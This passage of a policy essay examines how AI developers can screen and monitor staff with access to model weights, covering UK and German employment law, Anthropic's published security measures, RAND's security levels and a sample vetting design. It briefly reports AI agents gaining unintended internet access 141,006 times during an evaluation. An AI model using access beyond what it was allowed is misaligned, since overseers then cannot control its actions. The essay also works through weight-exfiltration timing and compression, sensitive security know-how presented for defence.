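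The Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer could therefore have to show one regulator that it screens its staff and another that it has not collected too much information about them.

### Works councils

In some member states, employers must also involve staff representatives. In Germany, the staff of a company with at least five employees can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor behavior or performance, so the employer cannot introduce one until the council agrees or a conciliation board settles the dispute. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of monitoring staff, whatever the employer's purpose, so it would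 normally cover logs of who opens model weights.

Staff questionnaires, which could include a yearly declaration of foreign income, also need the works council's approval. The council is likely to accept a log of copied weights more readily than a log of everything an engineer types. It may also ask the developer to promise that managers will not use the logs to judge performance, which the developer can easily do if it only wants to prevent theft.

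In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its elected staff committee before it introduces monitoring, but it does not need the committee's agreement.

### Criminal records in the UK

A UK employer can ask applicants for an ordinary technical job only about unspent convictions, according to *Employment Screening* (2023) by the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises businesses on security. Under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. In England and Wales, for example, an 18-month prison sentence for fraud becomes spent four years after it ends, if the person commits no further offense. The person can then lawfully answer that they have no convictions.

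An employer can ask to see a basic certificate, which lists unspent convictions. Standard and enhanced certificates also show spent ones, but employers can request them only for listed jobs. The list includes some jobs relevant to national security, such as air traffic control, but not AI engineering at a private company. An employer commits an offense if it gets around this limit by making applicants request their own police records under data protection law.

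These rules leave little room for continuous checks. The official service for keeping certificates up to date covers only standard and enhanced certificates, so a developer would have to ask its engineers for new basic certificates each time it wanted to recheck them. It would also need to meet one of the conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018 for using criminal-record data. The developer could more easily justify rechecking someone who moves to a team with access to model weights than rechecking everyone every month.

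### Nationality discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, which it defines to include nationality and national origin. Unlike the main US rule on citizenship discrimination, it also protects people on work visas. An employer must check that an engineer has the right to work in the UK, but normally cannot prefer British applicants after that.

Under the Act's exceptions, an employer can require a particular nationality if the job needs it and the requirement is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Discrimination by nationality is also lawful where legislation or certain government rules require it. Section 192 permits proportionate acts to safeguard national security. A private developer could in principle rely on that section because it is not limited to public bodies, whereas the US exception requires a federal statute or executive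 order.

In February 2025 a London employment tribunal rejected Tianlin Xu's claims of direct and indirect race discrimination in *Ms T Xu v Binary.ai Ltd and James Patrick-Evans* (2025). Xu, a Chinese scientist, had applied for a job at a British AI company whose defense work required security checks, and the company chose another candidate. McCulloch (2025), in *AI company did not racially discriminate against Chinese candidate, rules tribunal*, describes the ruling as allowing employers to refuse Chinese nationals sensitive national security jobs, and extends it to people from Russia, North Korea and Iran.

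That lesson is too broad for most AI developers. An employment tribunal's decision does not bind other tribunals, and a developer of commercial models may have no defense contract that requires security checks. If such a developer excluded all Chinese citizens from working on its model weights, it would have to show why access logs and declarations of outside income were not enough.

### What the security authority recommends

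NPSA suggests matching checks to the risk of the job. Its lowest level covers identity, the right to work and a signed declaration of convictions. The middle level adds a basic certificate, qualifications, a reference and a media search, and the highest adds more employment history and financial enquiries. NPSA does not treat financial checks as a core part of screening, which fits the weak evidence on credit history.

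Most of NPSA's advice on recruited insiders is in an older guide, *Ongoing Personnel Security* (2014). The guide cites a UK study in which people who had no malicious intent when they joined committed three-quarters of the insider acts. The study also counted theft and leaks, so the figure is not specific to spies, but it is consistent with the American cases.

The guide recommends making one manager accountable for bringing together what human resources, IT and security know about an employee, which nobody did in Jack Teixeira's case. It also recommends a confidential reporting line run independently of the department that investigates the reports, and advises employers to have each alert reviewed by someone who understands normal work. The guide's legal appendix predates the GDPR, so a developer should take the security advice from NPSA and the rules on monitoring from the ICO.

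The ICO requires employers to have a defined purpose for monitoring staff, so they cannot do it "just in case". They must use the least intrusive means and tell workers what they collect. They must also give workers their data on request, though exemptions apply (ICO, 2023).

### Whether AI staff can get UK vetting

UK Security Vetting, part of the Cabinet Office, carries out most national security vetting. An engineer cannot apply alone, because the agency returns any application without a registered sponsor. According to the agency's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, a sponsor needs approval from a government department's security authority or, at a contractor with Facility Security Clearance, from the contractor's site security controller. Facility Security Clearance is the British counterpart of the American facility clearance, and a company normally gets it through a government contract.

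As in the United States, an AI firm's staff could therefore get vetting if they worked on a sensitive government project, but not merely because they had access to valuable commercial weights. But a developer can copy the government's Baseline Personnel Security Standard, because ordinary employers can run its checks. These cover identity, the right to work, three years of employment history and unspent convictions.

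Staff remain under review after vetting, and anyone who doubts a cleared person's suitability can send UK Security Vetting an "aftercare incident report". If the government withdraws the clearance, a tribunal can still hear a claim that the real reason was discrimination. In *Home Office v Mr Mohammed Shah* (2025), an immigration officer who had lost his clearance and then his job claimed sex discrimination. The tribunal ordered closed proceedings, in which security-cleared lawyers called special advocates represent the claimant's interests but cannot freely discuss the secret evidence with him.

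### A report about a London engineer

Suppose Daniel, a British engineer in an AI developer's London office, has access to model weights. A colleague reports that Daniel is receiving undisclosed payments from a foreign company. His contract requires him to declare outside income, and the developer has told staff that it logs access to the weights for security.

The developer can ask Daniel about the payments, request the contract behind them, and search the public register at Companies House for any directorships. It can also review his access to the weights, because the report gives it a specific reason. It has no power to obtain his bank records and should stay out of his personal email. A new criminal-record certificate would not include the payments, and NPSA advises against using screening checks in an investigation.

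Questioning Daniel might lead him to destroy evidence. The ICO accepts covert monitoring in exceptional circumstances, if the employer has grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct and telling the worker would prejudice the investigation. Senior management must approve the monitoring, and the developer must write an impact assessment, limit the monitoring to a short period and stop when the investigation ends. The developer could probably learn enough at this stage by reviewing existing logs.

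The developer can record the colleague's report, Daniel's answer and what the logs show. It should label the report as an allegation and let Daniel correct mistakes. In the UK, the extra rules for criminal-offense data cover suspicions as well as convictions, so they apply if the file says that Daniel may have committed a crime. The developer could probably rely on the condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts. Daniel can ask for a copy of the file, but the developer can withhold material for as long as disclosing it would prejudice a criminal investigation.

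The developer can remove Daniel's ability to copy weights the same day. NPSA suggests agreeing with human resources and employment lawyers whether to restrict an employee's access, move them to another role or suspend them. Suspension should normally be on full pay. Dismissal is harder than in California, because British employees can claim unfair dismissal after two years' service, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027. The developer would need an honest belief in Daniel's misconduct, based on reasonable grounds and a reasonable investigation. Deliberately hiding outside pay might justify dismissal, but forgetting to declare a small teaching fee probably would not.

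If the US parent controls the servers that hold the weights, the London office can tell it to suspend Daniel's account without sending the whole file. If the parent needs the evidence, UK rules on transfers abroad apply, even if staff in California only view the file on a screen. Under the UK-US data bridge, in effect since October 2023, the London office can send the data without a special contract if the parent has joined the scheme and its certification covers staff data. Otherwise the two companies need an approved transfer contract and a risk assessment. In either case, the London office should send only what the parent's investigators need.

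The developer can also go to the police, and NPSA advises employers to do so early if they suspect a crime. Taking payment from a foreign company is not a crime in itself. But the National Security Act 2023 makes it an offense to take benefits from a foreign intelligence service in some circumstances, or to obtain trade secrets for a foreign power. The police may therefore want to know who owns the company.

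If Daniel worked in Munich, the developer could still ask about the payments and restrict his access. But if the office had a works council, the council would need to have agreed to the logging system beforehand. The developer would also need documented facts giving it reason to suspect him before it could search his data for evidence of a crime. A colleague's detailed account of the payments might be enough.

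## What AI developers do and what has been proposed

Several AI developers publish policies on catastrophic risk that partly describe how they protect model weights. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published enough detail to compare with SP 800-172. It describes fairly strong limits on what employees can do with the weights, but it does not claim that these limits would stop a recruited insider who has access to the weights.

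### Which insiders Anthropic claims to resist

Anthropic protects its more capable models with a set of measures it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic describes the security measures as a defense against non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", but not against sophisticated insiders or state programs that target the company specifically, for example through "insider compromise". Anthropic says that defending against these threats would take more investment in security than it has managed so far.

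Anthropic defines "sophisticated" by access, not skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so a storage engineer with no skill at deception would count. The exclusion therefore covers almost everyone a developer would want to screen under 3.9.1e.

Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company then amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. It called the revision minor, but the change was large with respect to recruitment, because it put every employee working for a foreign state out of scope, however unsophisticated. Anthropic is at least being candid, since a promise to stop anyone a major intelligence service might recruit would be hard to believe.

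### Practices, goals and commitments

The February report lists ten notable security controls, several of which would directly hinder an insider. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, and technical controls block copying to outside storage. Anthropic also collects logs centrally and searches them automatically for anomalies.

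None of the ten is a background check. Anthropic may still vet staff, since it withholds some security details from the public to avoid helping attackers. Its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), refers to "regular-clearance" staff, which suggests internal levels of access, but doesn't explain how an employee gets a higher level.

Anthropic has considered a pilot of continuous vetting for high-risk roles, close to the government's version, with defined screening criteria and reporting requirements. The pilot was one of seven candidate security projects in a February list included in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). The company committed to starting one to three projects, and by April 2 it had chosen two others: a mock research environment under extreme security, and a way to verify which weights produced a model's output. The vetting pilot may have gone ahead outside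 the public list, but Anthropic never committed to it.

Anthropic's public plans put more weight on monitoring. By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI (Anthropic, 2026). That goes further than 3.9.2e, which doesn't clearly require a firm to look for anything.

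Records help only if someone examines them in time. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic's AI agents had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Records are also incomplete if employees can opt out of monitoring, as a small minority at Anthropic had done for Claude Code, its programming tool, in some cases because they handled user data. Such opt-outs are tolerable in a system meant mainly to catch misbehaving AI, but a recruited insider could use one to avoid being monitored.

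The table separates what Anthropic has promised from what it has described or merely recommended.

| Subject | What Anthropic has published | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Second person's approval for access to weights | In use by February 2026 | Description of practice |
| Limits on data leaving sensitive systems | In use by February 2026 | Description of practice |
| AI searches of records for concerning behavior by staff | Planned for January 2027 | Public goal, "not hard commitments" |
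| Continuous vetting for high-risk roles | Candidate for a pilot in February 2026, not chosen in April | Idea only |
| Preventing catastrophic harm by employees with the most access, including the chief executive | Recommended to the whole industry once AI can automate research | Recommendation that Anthropic won't promise to follow alone |
| Channel for staff to report breaches of the policy | In the July 2026 policy | Commitment |

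Outside reviewers have mostly examined topics other than the security of model weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. This shows that outside review can be blunt, but METR's review did not cover the security of the weights. Zvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report and had not. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures work.

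One critic doubts that Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all run cloud services that offer Claude. If their staff can access the weights, Anthropic has insiders whom it does not employ and probably cannot screen.

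An incident in April 2026 also involved people outside the company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company, much as in many of the espionage cases. Anthropic then contained the incident within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights.

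### What is known about other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several companies' policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for extra precautions. METR found provisions on model weight security in 11 of the policies it compared. But a company can describe encryption and access controls in such provisions without disclosing whether it vets its engineers, so readers can't use the comparison to rank these companies on screening or to tell which of them exclude state-recruited insiders.

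A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, personally estimated that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3 on a five-level security scale, and that a few were perhaps starting on level 4. The speaker acknowledged that no company states this publicly. If the estimate is about right, most were still working on level 3, which deals with ordinary insider threats.

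### RAND's five levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, and the security firm Pattern Labs. Level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against more capable criminal groups and insider threats, and level 5 against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An employee recruited by a major intelligence service could therefore require level 5 protection, even though insider threats first appear at level 3.

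According to a RAND newsletter, the report's advice for immediate action includes reducing the number of people authorized to access weights, setting up insider threat programs, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Reducing access is probably the best place to start, because screening and monitoring cost less when fewer people have access.

A later RAND study gives a clearer idea of how demands on personnel rise with the threat. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is about knowledge of how to build and train models, not the weights, and has its own five levels:

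- Levels 1 and 2 mostly extend ordinary security practice.
- Level 3 adds insider-risk controls and formal compartments, so that only people who need a particular insight have access to it.
- Levels 4 and 5 could require intensive vetting and isolated facilities.

RAND presents the last two levels as major trade-offs for an organization. That seems right for a research company, where people learn a lot from colleagues on other projects.

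Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program for the highest security level, covering five needs: personnel security, hardware, software, facilities and cross-cutting support. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, tries to set requirements for that level. A web copy of the standard assumes state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion and lists personnel vetting among its open questions. An adversary with that much money can offer an engineer more than any salary, and background checks cannot reveal in advance who would accept.

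### What Congress has asked for

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Defense Department's AI security framework to address insider threats, but that item concerns the department's own workforce. Two summaries give the impression that the section covers contractors' staff. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) lists insider threats among the risks the framework must address, and GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* lists "workforce risks". The framework must also include continuous monitoring, but Apollo Research describes the commercial platforms to be evaluated for this as monitoring AI systems, so they are not a form of continuous vetting for engineers.

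The framework could still affect many companies. According to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, it is meant for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, so it could cover a cloud provider that doesn't train models.

Section 6601 of the act directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states, according to Lawfare. That guidance could reasonably include advice on recruited insiders.

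The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June 2026, addresses the subject much more directly. It would have the Secretary of Defense issue guidance for certain AI contractors within 180 days on "insider threat, espionage, and other personnel-related security risks". The Secretary would then assess the risks within a year and update the guidance. The guidance would be voluntary, but it might give a developer filling in the blanks of 3.9.1e a better starting point than NIST does.

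### Having the government vet AI staff

A more ambitious idea would bring AI developers into something like the security clearance system. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) argues that AI labs working on potentially superintelligent systems should be "strategic national assets", not ordinary technology companies. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, expects cleared engineers and data scientists to become the gatekeepers of the AI systems that matter most for national security.

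Clearances would give a developer checks it cannot make itself, such as searches of government records, but they are a poor fit for its existing staff. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which is about bringing outside experts into government during a crisis, identifies clearances as a barrier because they take time and often only US citizens can get them. Many researchers already working at AI companies would face the same barrier.

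In June 2026 the White House chose a looser arrangement. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could do this by keeping any sensitive counterintelligence information and sending the company only a recommendation about access.

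This would avoid a problem with California's law on background reports, which lets candidates ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Just Security also suggests that Congress could override such state rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

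An engineer who loses access because of an unexplained government recommendation cannot correct a mistaken identity or explain an innocent foreign payment, and might have none of the appeal rights that come with a clearance. The company might have to defend its decision in court without knowing the grounds for it. At a minimum, the government should tell the engineer what kind of concern it has and let a cleared reviewer outside the investigating agency examine the evidence.

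### Objections from the workforce

AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown's CSET that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, in which 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Figures for individual companies are not public.

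The 70% figure overstates how many people a rule on foreign nationals would affect, because it includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons. The rule could still drive away people it does not cover, because a researcher choosing between California and Beijing may not wait to find out whether it applies to them.

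On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on June 30. According to Just Security, The Information reported that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models at all US labs.

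Just Security replies that vetting can help companies keep foreign researchers, who might otherwise be excluded altogether. Companies that handle export-controlled technology already use written plans that determine who has access to what. Under Just Security's proposal, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons-related abilities would get a deeper review, and the few who can move raw weights would get the most rigorous one. The argument is persuasive for most nationalities but weaker for Chinese researchers, because they may need individual licenses for some civilian technology and the military export rules generally exclude them.

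Neutrally worded vetting rules can also concentrate suspicion on one group. Just Security recommends following a military export rule that looks at "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of nationality alone. These include regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with a country's nationals. An engineer who phones her parents in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, and so do most people with family there. A private developer would do better to ask everyone about payments, outside work and approaches from foreign officials, to avoid national-origin discrimination.

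Staff may also fear that a security program will be used against critics. Anthropic's policy offers some protection. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously, choose among several recipients, and bypass the responsible officer if the report concerns that person. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns. But anonymity is harder to preserve in a company that records all its critical development work, because gathering evidence for a complaint will leave a record. The people who search the records for theft should therefore have no authority to search them for the source of a complaint.

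A government that vets a company's researchers also gains influence over the company. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary on the events of mid-2026, criticizes the administration for in effect licensing model releases when nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify. If officials vetted staff in the same way, they could delay a project by vetting five key engineers slowly, and nobody could prove the delay was deliberate. Participation is voluntary under the June memorandum, which partly addresses this risk. Published criteria, deadlines and leaving the final decision to the company would address it better. Without them, I expect a company that needs the same government's approval to release its models would find it hard to refuse an offer of vetting, even a voluntary one.

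### A design for 150 people

Suppose a California developer has no government contract and 150 employees who can access its model weights. The numbers and deadlines below are invented, and the developer would need a lawyer to check them against local law wherever it has staff.

It starts by asking what each person needs to do.

| Tier | People | Access they need | Checks before access |
|---|---|---|---|
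| 1 | 10 | Administer the storage systems, or approve transfers of weights | Tier 2 checks, plus an interview about outside interests |
| 2 | 40 | Run jobs on the raw weights inside a protected environment | Tier 3 checks, plus a criminal-records report that someone assesses individually |
| 3 | 100 | Use the model's outputs | Identity in person, degrees and past jobs confirmed at the source, and a declaration of outside work and foreign income |

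The 100 people in tier 3 don't need the weights. The developer can give them an interface that runs the model and returns its answers, which leaves 50 people with access to the raw weights. Anthropic's list of candidate projects included a pilot of such a system for all internal work. Building one may cost more than 100 background checks, but it will also protect the weights from people who pass the checks.

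Everyone renews the declaration once a year, and managers review each person's access every six months. Certain events trigger a review at once:

- a move to a higher tier;
- undeclared outside pay or an undeclared foreign contract;
- an attempt to copy weights outside the approved process;
- a colleague's report of a specific act, or a warning from the FBI.

Debt, a family visit abroad, political activity and a safety complaint do not trigger a review. Excluding them will sometimes mean missing a useful sign, but the evidence that they are warning signs is weak, and using them could make honest staff less willing to talk to security.

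When a report arrives, a duty officer follows a fixed timetable:

1. Within one hour, the officer removes the person's ability to copy weights or approve anyone else's request, and preserves the logs. Other work continues.
2. Within four hours, an analyst begins reviewing the last 90 days of access to weights. If the first results show unexplained copying, the officer suspends all access and puts the person on paid leave.
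3. Within one working day, someone asks the person for an explanation, unless the company's lawyers or the FBI advise waiting.
4. Within ten working days, a panel decides whether to restore, reduce or remove access.

One hour is demanding, but Anthropic's 90 minutes in April suggests it is not absurd. Because most reports will be wrong, a developer that acts this quickly has to start with a mild step. If a purchased background report prompted the action, the law may require the developer to give the person a copy before acting.

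The panel has three members: a research manager from another team, an employment lawyer and a senior security officer who did not investigate the case. Nobody the employee has complained about may sit on it. The panel gives written reasons. The employee can appeal to an outside reviewer within ten working days. The developer pays the reviewer a fixed annual fee, so that it doesn't depend on the result. The reviewer sees all the evidence, and the employee sees all of it except what would identify a confidential source.

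An employee whom the panel clears has a good claim to have the allegation erased, but the information may be useful later. A security official's memory of a fruitless interview in 1996 helped the FBI find Ana Montes four years later. The developer could seal a cleared employee's file from managers, let security open it only if a new and specific report arrives, and delete it when employment law no longer requires keeping it, or sooner in countries whose privacy law requires that.

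The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 provides only some of this.

| Part of the design | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Extra checks for people with access | 3.9.1e, but the developer chooses the checks |
| Access reviews every six months | 3.9.1e, but the developer chooses the interval |
| Restricting access and reviewing past actions after a report | 3.9.2e |
| Two people to approve a transfer of weights | SP 800-172's separate requirement on dual authorization |
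| New checks after a triggering event | SP 800-171 Revision 3 |
| Three tiers, and an interface for people who need only outputs | Added |
| Yearly declarations and a list of triggers | Added |
| Deadlines in hours | Added |
| Panel, appeal and deletion | Added |
| Limits on how much one person can copy | Added, though Anthropic describes a similar control |

### Why copying limits make screening less critical

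The trillion-weight model described at the start takes up two terabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second, an engineer could copy it in about 27 minutes, too fast for even the one-hour response described above to stop. If the developer limits each person to 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 200 days. By the time of a weekly log review, the thief would have taken at most 70 gigabytes, or 3.5% of the weights, which are of little use without the rest.

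A careful thief could compress the weights by storing each one in half a byte instead of two bytes. This would shrink the model to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and cut the time needed to copy it out to 50 days. The developer would still have seven weekly reviews in which to notice the theft. Several people working together could go faster, so the developer also needs a limit on the total amount of data leaving the environment. Legitimate transfers of the whole model would go through a separate process that requires two people's approval.

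Requiring two people also lowers the odds that recruited insiders could carry out a theft. If 2 in 1,000 people with access are recruits, as assumed earlier, the chance that a group of 150 includes at least one is about 26%. Screening that removed half of all recruits would reduce that chance to about 14%. If a theft needs two recruits, the chance that the group includes at least two is only about 4%, even without screening.

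This calculation overstates the protection the two-person rule gives, because it treats recruitments as independent. A foreign service that has one recruit can ask that person to help find another. A busy colleague may also approve a false request without being disloyal. Even so, the developer can test whether staff approve false requests by sending some, which is much easier than testing whether a background check finds spies.

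A tier 1 administrator who can switch off the limits is in nearly the same position as an engineer at a company without them, so changing a limit should also require two people. Extra screening is most worthwhile at tier 1 too, because the developer has only 10 people to check and can interview them properly.

Knowledge of how to train a model is harder to contain. A researcher can explain an important training method over dinner, and network limits can't prevent that. The compartments that RAND recommends can reduce how much any one researcher knows, but beyond that the developer has to rely on the researcher's loyalty and on colleagues to report possible recruitment attempts.
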